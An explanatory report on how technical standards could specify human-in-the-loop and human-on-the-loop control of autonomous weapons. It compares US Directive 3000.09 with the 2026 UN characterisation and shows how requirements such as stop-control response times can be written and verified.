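# Technical Standards for Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Control in Weapon Systems

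## How a weapon engages a target and what a technical standard does

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further human action. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Sari (2026) expects machine learning to bring a wider set of targets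 in a wider range of places.

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing how people should keep control of these weapons, and in September 2026 a UN group of government experts adopted by consensus the final report on its latest three years of talks. But "control" is too general a term for an engineer to build from, so someone has to specify what the operator must see, decide and be able to stop, how fast, and how to prove that the system meets these requirements. Engineers usually put such requirements in a technical standard.

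### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target or group of targets. In simple terms, it has six steps: detect, identify, select, authorise, engage and assess. Armed forces vary slightly in how they divide the sequence. US joint targeting doctrine uses "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess" for targets that appear at short notice (US Department of Defense, 2018), and the detail below mostly follows that version.

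Detection is the first sign that something is there, such as a heat source, a radar signal or a moving dot on a screen. Many detections do not lead to an immediate attack. Staff may discard the detection, put the object on a no-strike list, pass it to a slower planning process, or keep looking.

Staff identify the object by pointing more sensors at it and combining the data until they know what and where it is, accurately enough for the weapon they have in mind. A person or machine then has to keep watching it, because if a lorry drives behind a warehouse, a different lorry may come out the other side. If the track breaks, staff will probably have to fix the target's position again and may have to find it from scratch.

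Sari shows that target selection in NATO practice is a series of filters rather than a single choice. Political leaders decide which kinds of target may be attacked. Intelligence staff develop candidate targets, reviewers check each one against the law, commanders rank those that pass, and the crew that carries out the attack must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. When a machine does the last part of this work, its proposal to attack a particular object is a nomination.

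Authorisation is the decision to attack. American staff first validate the target separately against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They then estimate the damage to anything nearby and choose a weapon before someone approves the engagement. The department acknowledges that this process can take a lot of time.

Engaging a target means passing the order and carrying it out. American crews continue identification throughout the engagement, checking for changes that might affect the decision, and a person can still call off the attack during this stage. Assessment comes last and determines whether the weapon hit and what effect it had. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise another attack, but this is a new use of force, so the question of who approves it arises again.

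A person or a machine can act at each of these steps. Sari finds that software is used throughout the targeting process, though no existing system runs all of it. Project Maven, a US military programme, scans video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects, and passes the results to human analysts. Lawyers call this a decision-support system rather than a weapon because at least one human decision comes between its output and any use of force. In making that decision, the person sometimes settles an open question and sometimes only confirms what the software proposed.

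The steps can also overlap. When the system that detects a target also carries the weapon, American doctrine allows for finding and fixing the target at nearly the same time, with much shorter coordination and approval before the attack.

Three modes of control describe where the person stands in all this:

- **In the loop:** the weapon cannot engage until a person approves that engagement, as with the Reaper, an armed drone whose remote crew releases each missile.
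- **On the loop:** the weapon engages by itself unless a supervising person stops it in time, as the Phalanx does in its automatic mode.
- **Out of the loop:** once activated, the weapon selects and engages targets with no person able or expected to intervene, as with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches an area for radar signals and attacks any source that matches its library of hostile ones.

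| Step | Reaper | Phalanx, automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew and analysts, through the aircraft's sensors | The gun's radar | The munition's receiver |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | The gun's computer, using preset criteria | The munition, by matching signals to its library |
| Select | Crew or commander | The gun's computer | The munition |
| Authorise | A person, for each attack | The ship's crew, when they switch the mode on; they can still stop it | The launching unit, once, for whatever the munition finds |
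| Engage | Crew | The gun | The munition |
| Assess | Crew and analysts | The gun's radar and computer | Other people or sensors, later if at all |

Every column involves some human decisions. The people who launch a Harpy choose the class of target, the area and the moment. Sari argues from cases like this that neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automatic, even in a weapon properly called autonomous. But nobody chooses the particular radar that the Harpy hits. Governments still disagree about exactly where to draw the lines between the modes.

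### What the human role is for

Much of the case for keeping a person in the sequence is legal. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, imposes three main duties on attackers. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) traces them to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. They are also generally considered customary law, which binds all parties to a conflict.

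Distinction (Article 48) is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering become protected. A crew that sees a warm engine in a field at night has to establish whether it belongs to a tank or a tractor. A missile in flight is much easier to classify than a farmhouse, because the missile remains a military objective, while the farmhouse becomes one when soldiers start firing from it and may cease to be one an hour later. The ICRC thinks it difficult, if not impossible, for a weapon with a target description fixed in advance to account for such changes.

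Proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a lorry full of ammunition is proportionate on an empty road but very likely disproportionate beside a crowded market. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so somebody has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

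Precautions (Article 57) are the steps attackers must take to meet the other two duties. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For example, if a bus drives onto a bridge shortly before a planned strike and the harm would now be excessive, those in charge must call off the strike. This duty affects engineers most directly, because a supervisor cannot cancel an attack if the weapon has no way to receive the command.

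Boulanin and colleagues concluded that international humanitarian law does not settle in general what type and degree of human-machine interaction it requires. On one reading, a military may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. On another, the law also requires people to make the legal evaluations. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds the second view, that machines can carry out technical tasks but people must determine whether an attack is lawful.

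The ICRC also wants commanders to settle the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate the weapon, for the whole area and period in which it will be active. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the actual object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it at activation. If the ICRC is right, lawful use depends mostly on operating limits, which are the bounds set before activation on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. If Sari is right, verification must also continue after activation. Either a person looks again, or the weapon's own matching does part of the verifying and must be accurate enough to do so. In both cases, somebody must write down what the weapon has to do in terms that others can check.

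### What a technical standard adds

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements for a product or process, precisely enough for someone else to check whether they are met. It differs from a law, a policy and a rule of engagement, which is easiest to see by comparing how all four deal with calling off an attack.

The law binds states and individuals, and a person who breaks it may face trial. It obliges attackers to cancel an attack when the target turns out to be civilian, but it does not specify response times or radio links. A policy is a government's instruction to its own departments, which the same government can rewrite. For example, a defence ministry might order that every weapon of a certain class have a means of stopping it. Rules of engagement are orders to forces about when they may use force in a particular operation. A commander might tell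 crews in one sector to break off if a civilian vehicle comes within 200 metres, and change the distance the next day. A technical standard would state how quickly the weapon must respond to the stop command and how a tester measures the response time. It usually binds nobody unless a law, a policy or a purchase contract cites it.

The central part of a standard is the requirement, a statement that a tester can show a product meets or fails to meet. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* deals with spacecraft, but its advice on wording carries over easily to weapons. "Shall" marks a requirement, "will" a fact or a statement of purpose, and "should" a goal. Each requirement expresses one thought, gives tolerances, and states what the product must achieve but not how.

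The sentence "The operator shall have meaningful control" fails as a technical requirement, even though it contains "shall". Its subject is a person, and NASA warns that sentences beginning "The operator shall" almost always describe operations rather than something the product must do. It also gives no way to measure "meaningful". The word "control" covers seeing the target, deciding about it and stopping the attack, any of which might work while the others fail.

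NASA also lists unverifiable words, including "adequate", "sufficient" and "appropriate". Yet the main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and drafts in the UN talks have referred to "context-appropriate" judgement and control. A policy or treaty text can reasonably use such words because it sets an aim for many different weapons, but someone must then turn them into requirements that can be verified.

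Here is one slice of the vague sentence, rewritten for a weapon with a supervisor. The numbers are only illustrative.

> The weapon system shall hold fire when the supervisor activates the stop control two seconds or more before firing, in at least 99 of 100 attempts, over the weakest data link on which the system may operate.

The requirement now has the weapon system as its subject, an action that a tester can observe, and a time, a success rate and a condition. The designer can still use a button, a switch or a pedal. The requirement also traces back to the legal duty to cancel an attack, so a reader can see why it exists.

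A standard also needs requirements for what the supervisor sees and how long before firing the warning comes. Training and staffing need requirements too, but NASA would keep these separate from product requirements and address them to whoever is responsible, as in "The armed service shall certify each supervisor every twelve months."

### Showing that a weapon meets a requirement

NASA recognises four methods of showing that a product meets its requirements, and the stop control can illustrate them all.

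**Inspection** means looking at the product, or at its drawings and records. In NASA's example, someone looks at a safety pin to confirm that it has the required red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight". An inspector could also confirm that the weapon has a stop control with the right label.

**Analysis** predicts performance by calculation or simulation, generally when there is no finished product to try out. An engineer might add up the delays in the control, the data link and the firing computer to check that the total is under two seconds.

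**Demonstration** shows that the product does what it should, without gathering detailed data. For example, a pilot can sit in a cockpit mock-up and reach for every control, or a supervisor in winter gloves can reach for the stop control.

**Test** produces detailed measurements under controlled conditions and takes the most resources of the four. Here it would require instruments on the weapon, a deliberately weakened link, and a great many stop commands sent at different moments. A hundred commands would be too few, because a weapon that responds correctly to only 97% of stop commands over the long run would still have about a one in five chance of failing no more than once in 100.

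When a requirement involves an operator, the people in the trial have to resemble the real operators in size, skill, training, clothing and equipment. Engineers call this "human-in-the-loop" testing, which is confusing in this field because the phrase refers to the trial, not to whether the weapon needs approval to fire.

All four methods are forms of verification, which means checking whether a product meets its specified requirements. Validation means having typical users try the product under realistic conditions to see whether it suits its intended use. The difference matters for human control because a stop control could pass every check above while tired supervisors, six hours into a shift, press it too late or never press it.

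Verification also holds only until the design changes, and new software changes the design. NASA verifies a design once, however many units are built, provided the design stays the same. The ICRC objects to weapons whose machine learning alters their behaviour after activation, because users can no longer predict what the weapons will do. A tester would object for a similar reason, since the weapon in the field would no longer be the one that was tested.

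Anyone writing a standard for human control of weapons must therefore decide what it should specify about what the operator sees, decides and can stop, and how fast. They must also work out how a tester can show that a weapon and its crew meet the standard, and how the requirements and the tests change depending on whether a person approves each attack, only supervises, or is not watching at all.

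## In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop: where the lines fall

The Reaper, the Phalanx and the Harpy are clear examples of the three modes of control, but many weapons fit less neatly. Neither the Pentagon nor the UN expert group sorts weapons by these three names. If a standard required only that a weapon be "in the loop", the manufacturer, the tester and the government's lawyer could each interpret it differently.

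A weapon is in the loop only if a person approves a particular target or group of targets. Switching the weapon on or approving a list of target types does not count. A weapon is on the loop only if its supervisor gets some sign that an attack is coming, has a stop control that reaches the weapon, and has enough time to use it. If someone is watching a screen but cannot stop the attack, the weapon is out of the loop.

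### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant, after activation, to attack nothing except "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An **autonomous weapon system** can, after activation, choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".
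- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous one whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Semi-autonomous corresponds roughly to in the loop, and operator-supervised to on the loop. Operator-supervised weapons still count as autonomous, and the remaining autonomous weapons are out of the loop. Other writers use these terms differently. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, applies "semi-autonomous" to on-the-loop weapons, so a buyer who reads that word in a brochure cannot tell whether the weapon needs human approval before it fires.

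The department's categories do not fit the three modes exactly in two places. First, an operator can select a whole group. The department's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and it sets no maximum size. A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore pick which tank in the formation to hit.

The directive's definition of supervision also does not quite match the on-the-loop definition above, because it depends on damage rather than on the individual engagement. If a supervisor is too slow to stop a gun's first burst but can shut the gun down before the second, that could satisfy the directive, provided the department considers the damage from one burst acceptable. The first burst would still not be an on-the-loop engagement, because nobody could stop it in time.

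### The UN characterisation

The UN experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols already cover mines and booby-traps. Sari traces the many drafts of their text on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In November 2024 it covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention. By June 2026 the experts had dropped the "or", so a system had to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" to qualify.

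Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the version the group adopted in September. It covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", without intervention by a human operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". The June draft did not mention loss of life.

A harder drafting problem was whether an operator who sets target parameters has selected the target. Autonomous weapons generally work from a target description that people have given them, so if writing the description counted as selecting the target, hardly any weapon would be autonomous. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), still classified a system as autonomous when a human operator had set its target parameters. In March 2026 the draft gained an exception for attacks in which people choose the specific target, and by June the exception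 extended to a "group of targets", which could mean four tanks in a field or every tank in a country.

On the evening of the adoption, the chair put an interpretation on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, a system does not meet the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined a "specific group of targets", such as a formation they have identified, but it does if they have fixed only a category and the system determines which objects in that category to engage. No delegation objected when the chair offered the floor, though Turkey said it regards the whole characterisation as descriptive.

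The two texts agree closely on this point, since under the directive a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group and a model of tank is not. But under the directive, whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on what its users intend it to engage, while the UN characterisation depends on what the system can do. The chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function.

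A drone might have software that can hunt for any tank but be authorised only to attack a tank that an operator has marked. The Pentagon could class it as semi-autonomous because nobody intends to use the hunting function. Under the UN text, the drone seems to be covered because of its capability, but exempt under the exception for specific targets each time an operator marks a tank. The chair answered that states should read the two sentences "together and consistently", which does not settle whether the drone is covered.

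The two texts also differ on the kind of harm they cover. The directive includes non-lethal and non-kinetic force, while the UN text covers only weapons that can kill. An autonomous weapon that only disabled electronics could therefore fall under the directive but not the UN text. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) had called the July draft's characterisation "workable and principled" and warned states not to reduce its scope.

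### Hold or fire when nobody responds

An outsider has trouble checking what a government intends to do with a weapon, and may have no access to the software that determines what the weapon can do. The no-response default is easier to observe. This is what the weapon does when it has selected a target that no person chose and the person in charge does nothing. If the weapon holds fire, a human is in the loop. If it fires, the human is on the loop if someone could have stopped it, and out of the loop otherwise.

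The test for human control has to start when the machine selects a target. If it started at launch, almost every guided missile would count as autonomous, because a missile in flight keeps going whether or not the crew acts.

A fire-and-forget missile, for example, steers itself after launch, and some types lock on to the target only once they are in the air. Under the directive, such a missile is semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the area the seeker covers when it switches on are those they chose. The missile is not launched unless the crew acts. Once launched, it needs no further input from the crew, who have already chosen the target.

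This works as long as the crew is right about what the seeker will find. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in a minute, and by then a bus may be where the tank was. If the bus matches the seeker's criteria, the missile attacks it without anyone's approval. Sari notes that the classification changes once the launch settings let the seeker acquire any target of a given class within a search area, even if the missile itself is unchanged.

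The Harpy, a loitering anti-radar munition, is an example of that wider search. A crew can fire an ordinary anti-radiation missile at a single air-defence radar they have already located, and the missile uses the radar's signal only to improve its aim. The Harpy searches a whole area and, if nobody responds, attacks a radar that no person selected. This makes it autonomous under both the directive and the UN text.

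A close-in defence gun such as the Phalanx, in automatic mode, also fires if nobody responds. Governments have still disagreed about what to call it. Sari reports that in 2018 the United Kingdom accepted that the Phalanx could detect a target using parameters set by its controller, but denied that it could both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Lundgren and Wood cite British doctrine from 2017 that reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, the government could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The no-response test does not require a judgement about what a weapon understands.

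A rocket interceptor battery can't be classified by name alone. *Warfare* lists Israel's Iron Dome among out-of-the-loop weapons because its radar finds objects and its software judges from their direction and speed whether to engage, but adds that such systems "may allow for human control". If a crew member has to approve each interception, the battery is in the loop, and the rocket gets through if no one responds. If the battery launches unless someone cancels, it is on the loop at best. A designer could build both settings into one battery.

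Holding fire is not always safe here, since the rocket may land on a town. The UN text may still cover the battery even though no one is aboard the rocket. Lundgren and Wood think the text is far too broad, because many systems built only to hit objects are still "capable of" killing someone, for example when debris falls on an inhabited area.

The SGR-A1 is a South Korean sentry gun for the border with North Korea. It treats anyone who enters the demilitarised zone as an enemy and uses voice recognition to check for an access code. If the person doesn't give the code, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a more lethal weapon. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a setting in which the gun fires by itself. In 2010 a spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, denied that it could fire automatically at anything it detected.

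The project is highly classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. An operator can override the gun, but this does not show that a human is in the loop, because on-the-loop weapons can be overridden too. Someone with access could settle the matter by placing a dummy in front of the gun in each of its settings and checking whether it fires without operator input.

In the last case, an operator approves a drone attack on one lorry, then jamming cuts the link and the drone carries on. The drone is still attacking the target a person approved, much like a missile in flight, so the engagement is still in the loop. The comparison is weaker if the drone can circle for an hour before it strikes, and it no longer holds if the drone loses track of the lorry and selects another that looks the same, because nobody approved an attack on the second lorry.

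Silence is also ambiguous in this case, because the weapon receives no commands whether the operator is satisfied or the link is jammed. The directive calls for engagements to stay within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions. If that isn't possible, the weapon should terminate the engagement or obtain further input. A weapon with a dead link can only terminate, because it can't receive input.

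The table applies both sets of definitions to these cases. The classifications in the last column, and some in the column before it, are inferences from the wording rather than official rulings.

| Weapon | If nobody responds | Mode | US directive | UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile, one chosen target | Holds until launch | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
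| Ship defence gun, automatic mode | Fires | On the loop, if the supervisor has time | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside, if its fire can kill |
| Interceptor battery | Depends on the setting | In or on the loop | Depends on its modes | Inside, if it can launch by itself and can kill |
| Loitering anti-radar munition | Attacks | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Inside, if its attack can kill |
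| SGR-A1 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Inside, if it can fire by itself |
| Drone completing an approved attack without a link | Attacks the approved target | In the loop, until it loses that target | Semi-autonomous, until then | Outside, until then |

### Whether a supervisor without time still counts

The no-response test separates weapons that wait for a person from weapons that do not. It cannot separate on-the-loop weapons from out-of-the-loop weapons, because both fire by default, and some writers doubt that there is a real line between them. *Warfare* describes the difference as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a given area and that a commander can switch on and off. The entry still classes the gun as out of the loop, arguing that such weapons often operate where oversight is "impossible or impractical" and that a person's ability to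 monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine".

To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor has to notice it, judge that it is wrong and press the control. A trained person might stop most wrong attacks with a minute to do this, some with ten seconds, and practically none with half a second. Supervision is therefore only nominal when the time is very short, but there is no particular second at which a supervised weapon becomes an unsupervised one.

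That last point is correct, and it matters for procurement. A weapon with a supervisor and a stop button is not on the loop if the supervisor always presses the button too late. But a standard can still set a threshold on a gradual scale, just as legislators set a blood-alcohol limit even though driving gets steadily worse with drink. It could require trained supervisors to stop, say, 95 out of 100 wrong attacks in a realistic trial, and treat any weapon that falls short as out of the loop. The people writing the standard would have to defend that number and work out how much time the supervisor really has.

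Some of the differences are also differences in kind. If a weapon cannot receive a stop command, its operator is out of the loop even if the attack takes an hour. A supervisor who is too late for one engagement may be in time for the next. If a gun mistakes a friendly helicopter for a missile and fires within two seconds, the crew probably cannot save that helicopter, but they can switch the gun off before a second one arrives. If they couldn't switch it off, they could lose both. The crew is therefore out of the loop for the first engagement and on the loop for later ones.

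The argument from degree also does not change the in-the-loop boundary. If a weapon holds fire by default and the operator runs out of time, it does not attack. Time pressure may well lead operators to approve attacks without checking them properly, which is a serious weakness of in-the-loop control, but the weapon still holds fire when they do not respond.

### Whether one label can describe a whole weapon

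None of the three labels shows which of a weapon's functions people control, though they may control some closely and others not at all. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide itself to impact, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A weapon that automates all these functions gets the same label as one that automates only the final guidance.

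The mode can also change between missions. A ship's gun might need approval for each engagement in a crowded strait but fire without it during a missile attack in open ocean. The boundaries of the weapon can be unclear too. The UN text covers combinations of weapons and other components, and Sari points out that the autonomous functions may be in either the weapon or the other components. The launcher could be a simple machine controlled by software in a vehicle several kilometres away.

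Several proposals from 2026 respond to problems like these. Sari argues that the UN debate has put too much weight on the words joining "identify", "select" and "engage", and should look at how work is divided between operator and system. Lundgren and Wood would keep one broad base definition and add terms for the particular weapon and purpose, so that a tester and a treaty negotiator could use different definitions built on the same base.

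They also want the base definition to be neutral. Requiring a weapon to learn while in use, for example, would nearly end the debate before it began, since such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the necessary tests. A definition can also be too broad. They argue that the Pentagon's, read literally, could cover combat dogs and the "bat bombs" of the Second World War.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours the smaller change of updating the existing American definitions. The UN wording may also change. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the CCW review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

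A good reply to the objection is that officials need a yes-or-no answer on whether a weapon requires special review, and a description of each function in each mission does not provide one. For review purposes, the Pentagon treats any weapon with an autonomous mode as an autonomous weapon, even if it has other modes, with exemptions for some uses. This is a sensible way to decide whose approval a weapon needs, but it does not tell an engineer what to build, because two weapons can go through the same review with quite different arrangements for the operator.

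Listing modes by function has its own weakness, because the functions depend on each other. Suppose software draws a box around an object and labels it "tank", and a person then approves the attack. The list would assign identification to the machine and authorisation to the person. But if the person can see nothing except the labelled box, the approval is only as reliable as the software's identification.

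### What to specify in place of a label

A standard can keep the labels for sorting weapons and base its requirements on four variables, whose values are fixed separately for each of the weapon's settings. The example below uses illustrative numbers for an imaginary ship's gun.

| Variable | Crowded strait | Missile attack in open ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Function covered | Authorising an engagement | Authorising an engagement |
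| No-response default | Hold | Fire |
| Time available | 20 seconds to approve before the chance is lost | 8 seconds to stop the gun after the first warning |
| Scope of one human decision | One object that the operator has seen | Any incoming missile in a set sector for 30 minutes |

The function comes first because the other three entries cannot be interpreted without it. For example, a hold default is a strong safeguard on authorisation but not on switching between cameras. If software performs identification and selection, the standard would need a separate entry for each, and a statement of what the operator can see independently of the software.

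The default has to cover every reason an operator might not respond, including being undecided, asleep or cut off. When time runs out, a ship whose gun holds fire by default loses a chance to defend itself, while a gun that fires by default leaves the supervisor no chance to prevent a mistake. In both cases, the stated time available should be the time the person has left after delays in the sensors, the display and the link.

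Scope is the easiest variable to overlook, and too broad a scope can weaken human control even when the other variables are satisfactory. For example, a weapon might hold fire until a commander approves a target group, and give the commander ten minutes to decide. The first three variables would suggest strong human control. But if the commander may define the group as "all vehicles in the valley until dusk", one approval authorises every attack in that period, including attacks on vehicles that have not yet arrived. A standard therefore has to state how many objects one decision may cover, whether the person must have seen each of them, and when the approval expires.

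## What law and policy require of human control

A defence ministry would find little in law or policy to help it set those four variables for a real ship's gun. The main texts contain no number of seconds and no maximum number of targets. They contain phrases about the human role, which different governments and campaigners defend, and some procedures for deciding whether a particular weapon satisfies those phrases.

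### Three phrases for the human role

Since 2012, US Directive 3000.09 has required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It doesn't specify how much judgment, by whom or at what point. Tan notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that their government had deliberately kept it vague because the right level changes with the environment. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, interprets the phrase as an informed human decision before the use of force. That interpretation leaves the timing open, since the decision could come one second or several hours before force is used.

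The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and many governments have since taken it up. It has no agreed definition either. Article 36's 2016 version requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, human judgement with a chance to intervene in time, and accountability afterwards. This is more useful to an engineer than the American phrase because it lists things the weapon must have, but it doesn't specify how much control is enough or whether a person must approve every engagement.

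The US government has consistently opposed this wording. According to Horowitz, this is because it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons in service do not meet, let alone unguided ones. The objection is fair against the strictest reading, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. It is weaker against Article 36's version, because a gun crew can know roughly where the shell will land and what is there.

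"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is the compromise in the UN drafts. It joins the American noun to the campaigners' noun and drops "meaningful", which some people resented. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event during the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS ties the phrase to a purpose, compliance with international law, and adds measures that states should take:

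- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- set operating limits, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself, or both;
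- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The list makes this phrase the most useful of the three for someone writing a standard, but the list contains no numbers, and "context-appropriate" leaves each state to decide what its context requires.

Suppose a crew launches a drone to hunt air-defence radars over empty desert for two hours, with no radio link. The American wording could allow this if the commander knew enough about the area and tests had shown that the drone attacks only radars. Many supporters of meaningful human control would reject it because nobody can intervene. The December draft would not rule out the drone just because it lacks a link, since a timer that disables it after two hours could replace a stop command.

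A newer phrase, "meaningful human command", shifts the focus from the operator's controls to the commander's orders. It is the title of a 2023 paper by the philosopher S. Kate Devitt, who proposes that a commander could set out beforehand what a weapon may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, which a patient can sign for a time when they will be unable to decide. Neither the December draft nor the American directive uses the phrase. The idea fits the desert drone well, but it doesn't help a supervisor who sees a mistake coming and needs a control to stop it.

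### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's directive covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so it applies to the Reaper as well as the Phalanx. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and cyber tools. Horowitz said that other policies already govern cyber tools (DefenseScoop, 2023).

Most of the duties fall on the people who design and test weapons. Besides leaving room for human judgment, the weapon has to:

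- work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts;
- keep each engagement within the intended time and area;
- be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, with protection against tampering and hacking;
- have an interface that trained operators readily understand, that shows the system's status, and that gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off;
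- use technology and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

The armed services must provide training and doctrine. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

Most of these are sound aims, but nearly all would fail NASA's standards for written requirements. The directive gives no test for "readily understand", such as how long an operator may take to understand the display or how often they may get it wrong. Each weapons programme has to set those limits itself.

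Some autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The first review comes before formal development but after prototyping and experiments, which the directive does not restrict. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They look at the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The second review comes before the weapon goes to the forces. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials expect test results, training and a full legal review. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the process, except for the legal review.

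Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist of rules that any weapon should already meet. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same condition;
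- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The Phalanx is exempt because it is a defensive gun, though it must still meet the design and testing requirements. Horowitz argues that the ordinary review process is good enough for types of weapons that navies have used for decades. But the exemption depends on what the weapon defends and what it shoots at, not on how much time the supervisor has, and guns that defend ships probably leave a supervisor less time than almost any other weapon in the arsenal.

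The directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz points out that the phrase does not appear in it, and that the drafters left it out on purpose. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses image-recognition software to find its own target after launch and cannot be recalled. In his view, the commander who authorised the use of force and the pilot who fired the missile have both exercised judgment. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a separate 2022 policy includes a commitment to keep a human in the loop for the actions critical to decisions about their use.

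Pentagon officials sometimes describe their policy differently from its written text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a June 2026 statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The statement fits the text if "the loop" means the whole operation, since somebody always authorises the mission. It cannot mean that a person approves each engagement, because the Phalanx in automatic mode would then violate the policy. A contractor should follow the written text.

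Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Outsiders also cannot see how officials apply it. DefenseScoop (2023) reported late that year that the Pentagon had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. No decisions have been published. This matters more than it might for a clearer rule, because a dozen published decisions would show what "appropriate" means in practice, much as court judgments show what "reasonable" means.

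### Attempts to change the American rules

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue an update to the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy had no fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

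The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military's use of AI, but it also requires AI technologies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This roughly describes a human supervisor's role, and the drafters of the update could use it to set a firmer standard than "appropriate". It is hard to predict whether they will, since the memorandum also contains lengthy criticism of bureaucratic delay.

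In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put provisions on autonomous weapons into its version of the annual defence bill, largely following the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the provisions keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also require systems to have supervision by human operators, a means of intervening or terminating, a fail-safe that allows manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection.

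The committee would also have written the Pentagon's review process into law, created a database of failures and near misses, and banned the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Read strictly, a duty to allow supervision would rule out the desert drone, which the directive permits. But the same provisions urge the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the senators probably did not intend this.

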